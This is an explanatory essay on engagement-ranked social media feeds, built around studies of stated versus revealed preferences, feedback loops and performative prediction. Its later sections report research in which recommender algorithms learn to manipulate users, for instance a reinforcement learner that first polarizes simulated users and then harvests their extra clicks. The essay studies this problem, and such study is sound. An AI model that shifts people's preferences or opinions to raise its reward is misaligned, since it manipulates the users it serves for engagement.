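The main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. Of those who got the "actual" recommendation, 52 percent chose to read it, compared with 40 percent for the "ideal" one. All participants then read their recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. On a seven-point scale, the "actual" group enjoyed their articles more (4.02 versus 3.52), but gave lower ratings for whether the article had made them better off (3.20 versus 3.91) and whether their time had been well spent (3.87 versus 4.26). The "actual" group was also slightly less inclined to use the service again.

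So the clicks did track enjoyment, but they were a worse guide to whether people thought the reading had done them good. One weakness of this evidence is that both the "ideal" preferences and the benefits are self-reported. People who like to think of themselves as readers of personal finance tips may give the answer that fits that self-image both times.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

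For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay kept the person from seeing them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

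A user's feed may be angry simply because they follow angry people. The audit therefore compares the ranked feed with the chronological tweets, the newest posts from the accounts the user follows, to measure what the ranking adds. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers varied for the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

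| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users only slightly preferred the tweets Twitter picked for them to the most recent ones, and among political tweets they preferred the most recent. Yet Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so by revealed preference it was clearly the better feed.

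The audit captured only one moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Rating twenty tweets in a row is also unlike scrolling past them. But the small overall gain is hard to reconcile with either the view that engagement ranking gives people what they want or the view that it gives them only what they hate.

### X's feed and its users' values

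In a second audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users about their values instead of about individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected their algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments then labelled the values each post expressed.

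The researchers used rank correlation to compare how important each value was to a person with how often it appeared in posts. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts. The ranking promoted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature.

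The negative figure describes the ranking's selection, not the whole feed. If the available content fits a user's values fairly well, a ranking that selects somewhat against those values may still produce a feed that agrees with them on balance, though less than the available content does.

To find out where the selection came from, Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did with posts.

| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
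|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly liked and reposted what agreed with their values, while their replies bore little relation to those values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded actions, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted predicted replies far above predicted likes. The researchers suggest a cycle in which people, Democrats especially, argue with posts they object to and so receive more of them.

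This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis of users' own actions covers 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. The ranking's correlation is also lower than that of any single action in the table, so users' own replies may not fully explain it. The model learns from everyone's engagement, which was less aligned with participants' values than their own likes and reposts were. The study is observational, and Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know why the gap was larger for Democrats. Democrats may argue more, or X may carry more right-wing content. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

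Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from the university institute that helped fund the work, makes two claims that the data do not support. The first is that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts suggest the opposite. The second is that the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading them, but the researchers studied the ranking in a single autumn and did not compare better and worse algorithms. X says it has since changed how it uses predicted replies.

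### The limits of asking

Both audits judge the feed by what people say they want, and both find that it falls short. But people's answers can be unreliable too. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* recounts a famous series of studies in which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two gambles. People chose one, then put a higher price on the other. The two questions ought to have the same answer, so at least one of the answers did not express a settled preference.

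People may not always have a settled preference to express. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes a continuing debate over whether choices reveal preferences people already have or people construct their preferences as they choose. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of how health economists survey the public, also gives reasons to doubt that people have complete and stable rankings, partly because working one out is so demanding. If so, the inversion problem is worse than the sonar comparison suggests, because a recommender may be trying to infer a preference that doesn't exist, while a submarine's crew is estimating the distance to a real rock.

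People also tend to describe their preferences in ways that make them look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person instead of themselves. All 20 had said they wanted reliable news but then engaged with unreliable sources in a mock feed. The feeds they built used more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed, and participants found them more satisfying. They still kept some posts because they were entertaining or suited the invented person's circumstances. The researchers had excluded four people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the study can describe how people think about the gap between the two but not how common it is.

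Another limit of stated preferences is that people may ask for a feed that agrees with them. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's twenty or so tweets by how much that person had said they wanted them. The resulting top ten was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's did. Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion on Facebook, where people's stated preferences were more open to other groups than their behaviour was. Perhaps people stand by favouring their own political side but regard favouring their own race as a lapse.

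Feeds built on values run the same risk. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that re-ranks users' feeds according to the weights they put on Schwartz's values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed greatly from their engagement-ranked feeds. This shows that the controls work, but not whether people are better informed or happier with the result. In his interview with 404 Media, Epstein called the prospect of "value echo chambers" scary, though he guessed that many people would, on reflection, ask for some variety.

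### What a machine learns from behaviour

According to one version of the integration claim, machines trained on human behaviour absorb human values. The audits partly support this. People's follows, likes and especially reposts match their stated values fairly well, so a feed trained on such behaviour could learn some of those values.

But behaviour also reflects things other than what people want, and a machine that only predicts behaviour cannot separate them. Kleinberg et al. illustrate this with baseball. The rule book defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, as a rectangle. Human umpires actually call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider than the rectangle. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, and more calls would make it reproduce the oval more exactly, even though any umpire would say that the rectangle is correct.

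Closer contact between people and machines mostly produces more decisions of this kind. Their effect on a feed depends heavily on which actions its designers count and how much weight they give each one. X favoured replies, the action least related to people's values in Epstein's data. The list of accounts a person follows is much less detailed than the history X keeps, yet it matched the person's values fairly well. X's ranking then selected against those values.

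## How users, publishers and the algorithm train one another

The audits of Twitter and X captured each feed at a single moment. But companies keep retraining their models on the behaviour that earlier rankings produced, so a bias in the current feed can enter the data used to train later models. Whether the bias grows or fades depends on how strongly people react to the feed and how strongly the ranking reacts to their behaviour.

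Suppose the woman's video app shows her five recipes and five quarrels, and she finishes two of the recipes and three of the quarrels. The difference could easily be chance. The company uses these records to adjust the model, and the app now shows her four recipes and six quarrels. This time she has no preference and finishes half of each, which is again two recipes and three quarrels. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the adjustment was correct. Dividing each total by the number of clips shown would reveal the mistake.

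### When the loop runs away

That remedy fails if watching the clips changes how much she likes them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled this case. They represent a user's interest in a subject by a number, μ, which is large and positive if she likes the subject and negative if she doesn't. In the simplest version, interest changes as follows each time the feed shows the subject:

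new μ = (1 + k) × old μ + b

k is how strongly present interest feeds into future interest, and b is a constant push up or down. Interest stays constant only at the resting point, μ = −b/k.

The table follows two people whose interest differs by only 0.1 at the start. The resting point is 1 throughout.

| Times shown | k = 0.2, person A | k = 0.2, person B | k = −0.2, person A | k = −0.2, person B |
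|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 2.92 | −0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 12.87 | −10.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With k at 0.2, the difference grows from 0.1 to almost 24, and of two people with nearly the same taste, one ends up devoted to the subject and the other repelled by it. With k at −0.2, both return to 1. In general, interest moves further and further from 1 if k is above 0, and settles at 1 if k is between −2 and 0. Below −2, it swings back and forth ever more widely. A negative k could describe someone who tires of a subject after seeing a lot of it. Nobody's interest can grow without limit, but the same results hold on a bounded scale, where interest moves towards one end if k is above 0.

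In this model, the user's psychology determines whether interest runs away. The recommender affects only how fast this happens, by showing the subject more or less often. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with runaway interests and compared five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. All except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's interests to five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly did this faster than two standard methods that inferred them from clicks, so better prediction sped up the narrowing.

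Showing some items at random usually slows the process, but a little randomness sped it up for the perfectly informed recommender by leading it to items that hooked the user faster. The best remedy in the simulations was to keep exploring at random while steadily adding new items, so that no item kept appearing indefinitely. Feeds have a constant supply of new posts, but this protects people less if their interests attach to subjects rather than single posts, since a new post can be about an old quarrel.

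All of this follows from an assumption about how people's interests respond to a feed. Jiang and colleagues did not measure that response in real people, and they note that interests are hard to observe.

### Predictions that influence their own outcome

A loop that settles can also mislead the company that runs it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. One of its examples is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A feed's predictions are performative because they determine what the user can react to.

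They illustrate the theory with a coin whose bias depends partly on the model's prediction, and the same arithmetic can describe a feed. Suppose a user finishes 70 percent of videos of quarrels when the model predicts 50 percent. For each point above 50 that the model predicts, the feed displays the videos a little more prominently, and the share she finishes rises by 0.2 points. After each round, the company retrains the model to match the share she finished.

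| Round | Model predicts | She finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

Perdomo and colleagues call the end state performatively stable, meaning that retraining the model on the data it produces gives back the same model. The prediction is now correct, but the model itself caused 5 of the 75 points, and the company could not discover this by checking the model's accuracy.

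The stable model doesn't have the smallest possible error either. If the model predicted 83 percent, she would finish about 77 percent. That prediction is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because behaviour is easier to predict the closer it is to certain. Retraining never reaches this prediction because each round takes the latest data as given, but a system that planned ahead might find it.

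Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit, and β how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Roughly, this means people must not react too strongly to changes in the model. In the example above, each round cuts the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction flips between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app might behave like this if it sent every driver to whichever of two roads had been empty the day before.

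*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. The neural networks behind modern feeds generally violate one, because their error doesn't have the single bowl shape the theorem requires. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the loop at X or TikTok settles. If it does settle, the model predicts its users well, but possibly because they have adapted to it, so stability is weak evidence that the model serves them.

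### MusicLab

The classic demonstration that early popularity leads to more popularity used much simpler software than a modern feed. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, MusicLab, where 14,341 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only song and band names. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song, and in a stronger version the site sorted the 48 songs by popularity. For each version, the researchers randomly divided the participants who saw download counts among eight separate worlds, which started from the same conditions and then kept their own counts.

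Different songs won in different worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. Stronger social influence made success both more unequal and less predictable. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), a reanalysis, reports that in four runs the most popular song had between 19 and 39.5 times as many downloads as the least popular song that anyone downloaded. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Lerman cites the experiment as showing that quality predicted popularity poorly, which is a little stronger than these results support.

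In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the true popularity ranking of the songs and showed the false one to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the MusicLab data and separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but made no material difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it, so MusicLab's loop did not need to change anybody's taste. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments. In one, by Hogg and Lerman, an item's place in the list had twice the effect of social influence.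 Another, with only ten songs, found no social influence, probably because people could try them all. People using a feed that picks 35 posts from a few thousand are much further from being able to try everything than MusicLab's participants were.

The loop can also favour good songs. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a market that ranks songs by quality instead of popularity. That market becomes predictable, and showing people the download counts makes it more efficient. But the site needs a measure of quality that popularity has not already influenced. MusicLab could measure quality from the choices of participants who saw no counts. A company whose users nearly all see ranked feeds has no such group unless it sets one aside.

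People sometimes resist the loop as well. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a working website to receive an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither. The extra upvote attracted further upvotes. The extra downvote attracted further downvotes, but users also added enough upvotes to cancel them.

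### A campaign to get people to sleep

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms promoted clips, generally under thirty seconds long, in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should rest. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

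The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Only 18 percent of the treated group received a reminder, against 2 percent of the control group, so the effect on the people it reached must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that the campaign nearly doubled their late-night use. After the campaign, total use remained 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher after eight weeks.

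Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and, as in the earlier gardening example, seldom showed them the videos that would have exposed the error. The reminders put a celebrity in these users' feeds. If they responded well, the recommender gained evidence about their tastes and kept using it after the bonus ended. The company had meant the reminders to reduce viewing, but the recommender still ranked videos by predicted engagement, so the responses helped it find more videos that these users would watch. Luo and colleagues call the result an "algorithmic nudge reversal".

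Several findings support this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's feeds contained a larger share of games (up 3.9 percent relative to the control group), anime (2.5 percent) and sports (1.3 percent), while the shares of books and current affairs fell. The categories that gained most tended to be those that were common in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. Use did not change for live streams, which this part of the recommender does not rank, or among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

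The platform chose the treated users at random, so the evidence that the campaign raised use is strong. The evidence for the mechanism is less direct, because Luo and colleagues inferred what the recommender had learned from what it recommended. The mix of videos shifted about as much during the campaign week as afterwards. That could reflect fast learning, but people who stay up later may also see a different mix because the platform recommends different videos at 3 a.m. If the theory is right, the changes should be largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that prediction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also tested whether the clips worked as advertising for celebrity content and found little sign of it, though they could not fully rule out that the clips made people feel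 more attached to the platform.

The size of the effect is another reason to replicate the study. The platform serves an average user about 400 videos a day, and the campaign boosted at most one clip per person.

Luo and colleagues describe the new recommendations as a better match to users' preferences, because people watched a larger share of what the feed offered. But they did not measure welfare, and a person who watches more videos at 3 a.m. may well wish she had gone to sleep. The case gives some reason to doubt that people's corrections will steer a machine. The company itself attempted the correction but left the objective unchanged, and people's responses apparently helped the recommender optimize for that objective more effectively.

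### What likes and shares teach authors

People who post on social media can see within minutes how well a post has done and adjust the next one, whereas MusicLab's bands did not write new songs in response to the download counts. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage.

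The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the sample had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. They trained software to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. This estimate adjusts for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

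Brady and colleagues suggest that such a small effect could become large over time. That depends on how long the effect of each day's reward lasts. If each day's reward added 2.5 percent to the previous day's level, a user's outrage would double in 28 days. If the effect wore off overnight, it would never exceed 2.5 percent. They also found that recent feedback had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer. This is evidence against unlimited growth, though these people may have done most of their learning earlier.

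Such a correlation cannot establish cause, because people who are becoming angrier may also seek out angrier people. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 participants. Participants scrolled through a mock feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each chosen tweet received.

In one experiment, outraged tweets received more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the trials went on. The mock feed also influenced participants before they had received any likes. On their first choice, they favoured outrage by about five to one after a feed in which three quarters of the tweets were outraged, but favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to one after a neutral feed. In the other experiment, whichever kind of tweet had dominated the mock feed received more likes, and participants learned to post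 neutral tweets when those were the ones that got more likes. People can evidently learn to post either kind, so what they post depends heavily on which kind the platform rewards.

The experiments show that feedback can cause this learning, but not how much of it happens on a real platform. Participants were told to get as many likes as possible, and they picked ready-made tweets instead of writing their own. In the *Producer Engagement* experiment, real extra feedback hardly changed most people's behaviour. Brady and colleagues also measured only what people expressed, and someone who has learned that outrage gets likes may write angrily without feeling angry.

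Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that people overestimate how outraged a post's author is, especially people who spend a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In experiments, this error led people to overestimate how hostile the group's norms were. If people adapt their posts to the norms they perceive, they may be imitating anger that few others in the group feel.

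Ranking affects this process by determining how many people see a post, and so how many likes it can receive. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites earlier research in which each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets, and Brady's work suggests that the resulting likes encourage users to write more of them. Each step has some evidence, but the measurements come from different studies and different users, so the strength of the whole chain, from ranking to likes to angrier authors, is still a conjecture.

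### Ranking as selection on what people publish

Ranking could change what people publish even if no author learned anything. If angry users gained followers while mild ones became discouraged and left, the average post would become angrier even though nobody had changed their style. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". He argues that ranking systems reward some messages, that people who post learn from this what spreads, and that the information available to everyone gradually changes as a result.

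Users who are given different feeds in a randomized experiment still see posts from the same supply. If years of ranking have made that supply worse, comparing the users' opinions won't reveal the damage. Clementson concludes that mixed findings on short-term persuasion are compatible with serious risks to the wider supply of information.

His article is a commentary. The size of those risks depends on how quickly publishers respond. Suppose a tenth of all posts express outrage and earn 20 percent more engagement than the others. If the ratio of outraged posts to other posts also rose by 20 percent a month, half of all posts would express outrage after a year. If it rose by 2.5 percent a month, only 13 percent would.

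*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a theoretical model of the loop between what users do and what the ranking makes visible. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. But Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. He combined two large panel surveys of Americans, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, with records of participants' online activity.

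Garrett's result makes it less likely that a decline in the quality of posts is badly misinforming platform users. It doesn't rule out a change in what gets posted, which he did not measure, or false claims that reach light and heavy users alike. A more direct test would change the ranking for everyone in some self-contained communities, leave it alone in others, and compare what their members post over the following months. A platform-wide change, such as Facebook's 2018 reweighting, affects every author's incentives but leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

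## Whether the algorithm gains by changing its users' preferences

Feedback loops can change people as a by-product of ordinary ranking. In *Human Compatible*, Russell makes the stronger claim that a system built to maximize clicks does better by changing people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable than by showing them what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

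Russell's claim depends on three premises. The first is that the system has an incentive to change users' preferences, which it does if some preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants caused by what the system shows her, would bring in more clicks. The second is that the system can exploit this incentive, which requires that training can discover which items cause the shift. The third is that deployed systems have learned to do this on a scale that matters. Mathematics and simulations can establish the incentive and show that an algorithm learns to exploit it in a small artificial world, but the rest needs evidence from real platforms.

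Predictability gets a company more clicks only when it helps the system choose what to show. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable, but the system gets no clicks whatever it shows them. Suppose one user clicks on half of all recipes and half of all political posts, in no pattern the system can detect, while another clicks on every political post and no recipes. By showing the second user only political posts, the system can get a click on every post, compared with half the posts it shows the first user. Whether people with extreme views resemble the second user is an empirical question.

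### An incentive that appears over two rounds

Suppose a feed shows a user one item in each of two rounds. A neutral item has a 0.5 chance of a click in either round. A polarizing item has a 0.4 chance in the first round, but it makes the user like such items more, so another one in the second round has a 0.7 chance.

| First item | Expected clicks, round 1 | Expected clicks, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
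| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarizing | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A system that plans for both rounds shows the polarizing item. A myopic optimizer, which maximizes only the next response, shows the neutral item. Many planning systems discount the future by multiplying next-round clicks by a number γ between 0 and 1. Such a system then shows the polarizing item if 0.4 + 0.7γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, if γ is above 0.5.

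The incentive also depends on the user coming back. If the polarizing item drove away one user in five before the second round, its total would fall to 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.96, and the planning system would choose the neutral item too. Planning can therefore protect users from harms that would make them leave.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general result for a simple class of problems in which the user has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. The result applies when the system scores each round by the user's preferences at that moment, which is roughly what counting clicks does. If the system can get a higher long-run average score per round after the user moves to the second state than it ever could while the user stays in the first, then a system that plans far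 enough ahead will cause the move.

Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy. A myopic optimizer will keep choosing clickbait because it gets a click now and erodes trust only later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile to build up an addictive habit, which takes more steps than a myopic system could plan. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

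### Polarizing simulated users

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions, so the system can discover sequences like the one in the table. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied what such a system would do with political posts. They use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement.

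They call tampering "learnable" if the system can affect a user's opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. They say the system "exploits" it if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition doesn't depend on what the software intends, but on a real platform nobody can observe what the system would have recommended without that effect.

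In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender could gain by changing its users' preferences. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on each of the other types. Whenever the recommender showed users a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rose, up to a limit of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this reaction on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

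The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed posts from the user's own side and gained the extra clicks. It did the same with users who were not in its training data, but it did not try to polarize the centrist, whose clicks it could not increase.

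With the starting figures, the strategy can increase total clicks. Each right-wing post reduces expected clicks from the strong left user by 0.3. If seven of them were enough to bring her to the 0.75 limit, the algorithm would lose 2.1 clicks, but the next fifteen left-wing posts would get 5.25 more clicks than they would have before.

A cruder policy earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on tampering even though a safer policy would have done nearly as well. But about three of every ten random posts come from the opposing side, so this policy also polarized its users, though less. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender could earn without polarizing anyone.

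The simulation is good evidence that a standard algorithm can find and use a polarizing effect where one exists. It cannot show that real people react this way, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to do so. They also chose a simple form of the algorithm that provably approaches the best policy in a problem this small. A commercial system chooses among millions of items without that guarantee, and might never find the polarizing strategy.

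### How a myopic system can act as if it planned

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that even a myopic optimizer can learn to change its users' preferences, depending on how engineers train it. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not act on it however long it trained, and "revealed" if a change in the training method would lead the learner to act on it.

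In one of their tests, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so the choice resembles the one between the neutral and polarizing items. A program that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, which gives it −0.5 a round, although always cooperating would give it 0.

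With ordinary training, the myopic program defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, as a program that planned ahead would, although none of them took future rewards into account. Selection caused this, because a copy that happened to cooperate benefited from its own earlier cooperation, scored well when the copies were compared, and was copied in turn.

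Another myopic algorithm, Q-learning, failed the test without any competition between copies. In three runs out of five, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation in its data tended to coincide with rewards from earlier cooperation. A feed could make a similar mistake if it mostly showed polarizing posts to people it had already polarized. Those posts would have a high click rate, which might lead the model to rate them highly.

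Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Seeing an article made a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users came back less often when the feed served their interests badly. The system could improve its predictions by changing users' interests or by losing the users who were hard to predict. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually remained. Population-based training increased the shift only in systems that were right more than 60 percent of the time, and reduced it in less accurate ones.

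As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different environment after every step so that it doesn't benefit from changes it has caused. In the two-round example, suppose two feeds exchange users between rounds, and each then shows its new user whatever she is most likely to click on. The feed that showed the polarizing item in the first round gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks, and the other gets 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Swapping brought the programs in the simple tests close to their intended behaviour in most settings, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

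### Selection by retention tests

A company's randomized tests could have the same effect as population-based training if engineers keep the winning version of a feed and test variations on it. Suppose two versions are both myopic, but one has a weight that happens to favour polarizing items. The neutral version wins a one-round test by 0.5 to 0.4, but the polarizing version wins a two-round test by 1.1 to 1.0. The length of the test acts as the planning horizon, and this can happen without anyone at the company knowing why the winning version won.

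To measure retention, a company has to keep each user in the same test group for weeks, which is the opposite of context swapping. A version of the algorithm that changes its users' preferences therefore continues to serve those users and gets any benefit from the change.

Tests can also miss effects on who stays. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024), a theoretical paper, points out that a company first tries a new algorithm on the mix of users that the old one retained, so the early results may favour the wrong algorithm. If a new feed slowly drove away people with moderate views, a short test would mostly measure how users responded before those people left.

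It is unknown how strongly such tests select for preference shifts. They can do so only if the versions differ in how they change people, and by enough to affect the result. Even a clear improvement in retention would not show whether the system had changed its users' preferences. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) note that an outsider can't tell whether a system is serving its users very well or has altered their preferences until its service looks good.

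### How far ahead deployed systems look

Several companies now optimize for more than the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on a video platform with 40 million users that compared reinforcement learning with a policy that looked one step ahead. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85 percent more videos, and views of ten seconds or longer rose by 15.81 percent. The method optimizes for engagement within a single session, which is probably too short to change someone's politics.

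Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tried a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system designed to maximize the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and an author. In late 2024, the company used it for a fifth of the users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent, a gain that the company considers highly significant at its scale.

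Pinterest, where people save pictures of things like recipes and furniture, has published the most detail. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how its ranking model predicts what will happen later in the session if a user opens a picture. The model adds up later saves, downloads and screenshots, counting them less the further off they are. Engineers tune the weights on these predictions to improve retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. In tests lasting three to four weeks, rewarding downloads and screenshots increased the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 percent.

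One of the rewards in Pinterest's system is explicitly for getting users to adopt new interests. If a user engages with a picture that resembles none of her established interests, that example counts double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who were active in two or more areas of interest rose by 0.18 percent. A large company has therefore deployed a system that it rewards for changing what users engage with, partly to retain them. But the change is towards wider interests, whereas Russell's argument implies that interests would become narrower and more predictable.

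Wang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed. A user who starts saving pictures of greenhouses may have acquired a new taste, or she may have wanted a greenhouse for years without knowing that Pinterest had pictures of them. Introducing someone to a video channel can make her next clicks more predictable without changing what she wants, because she now knows the channel exists.

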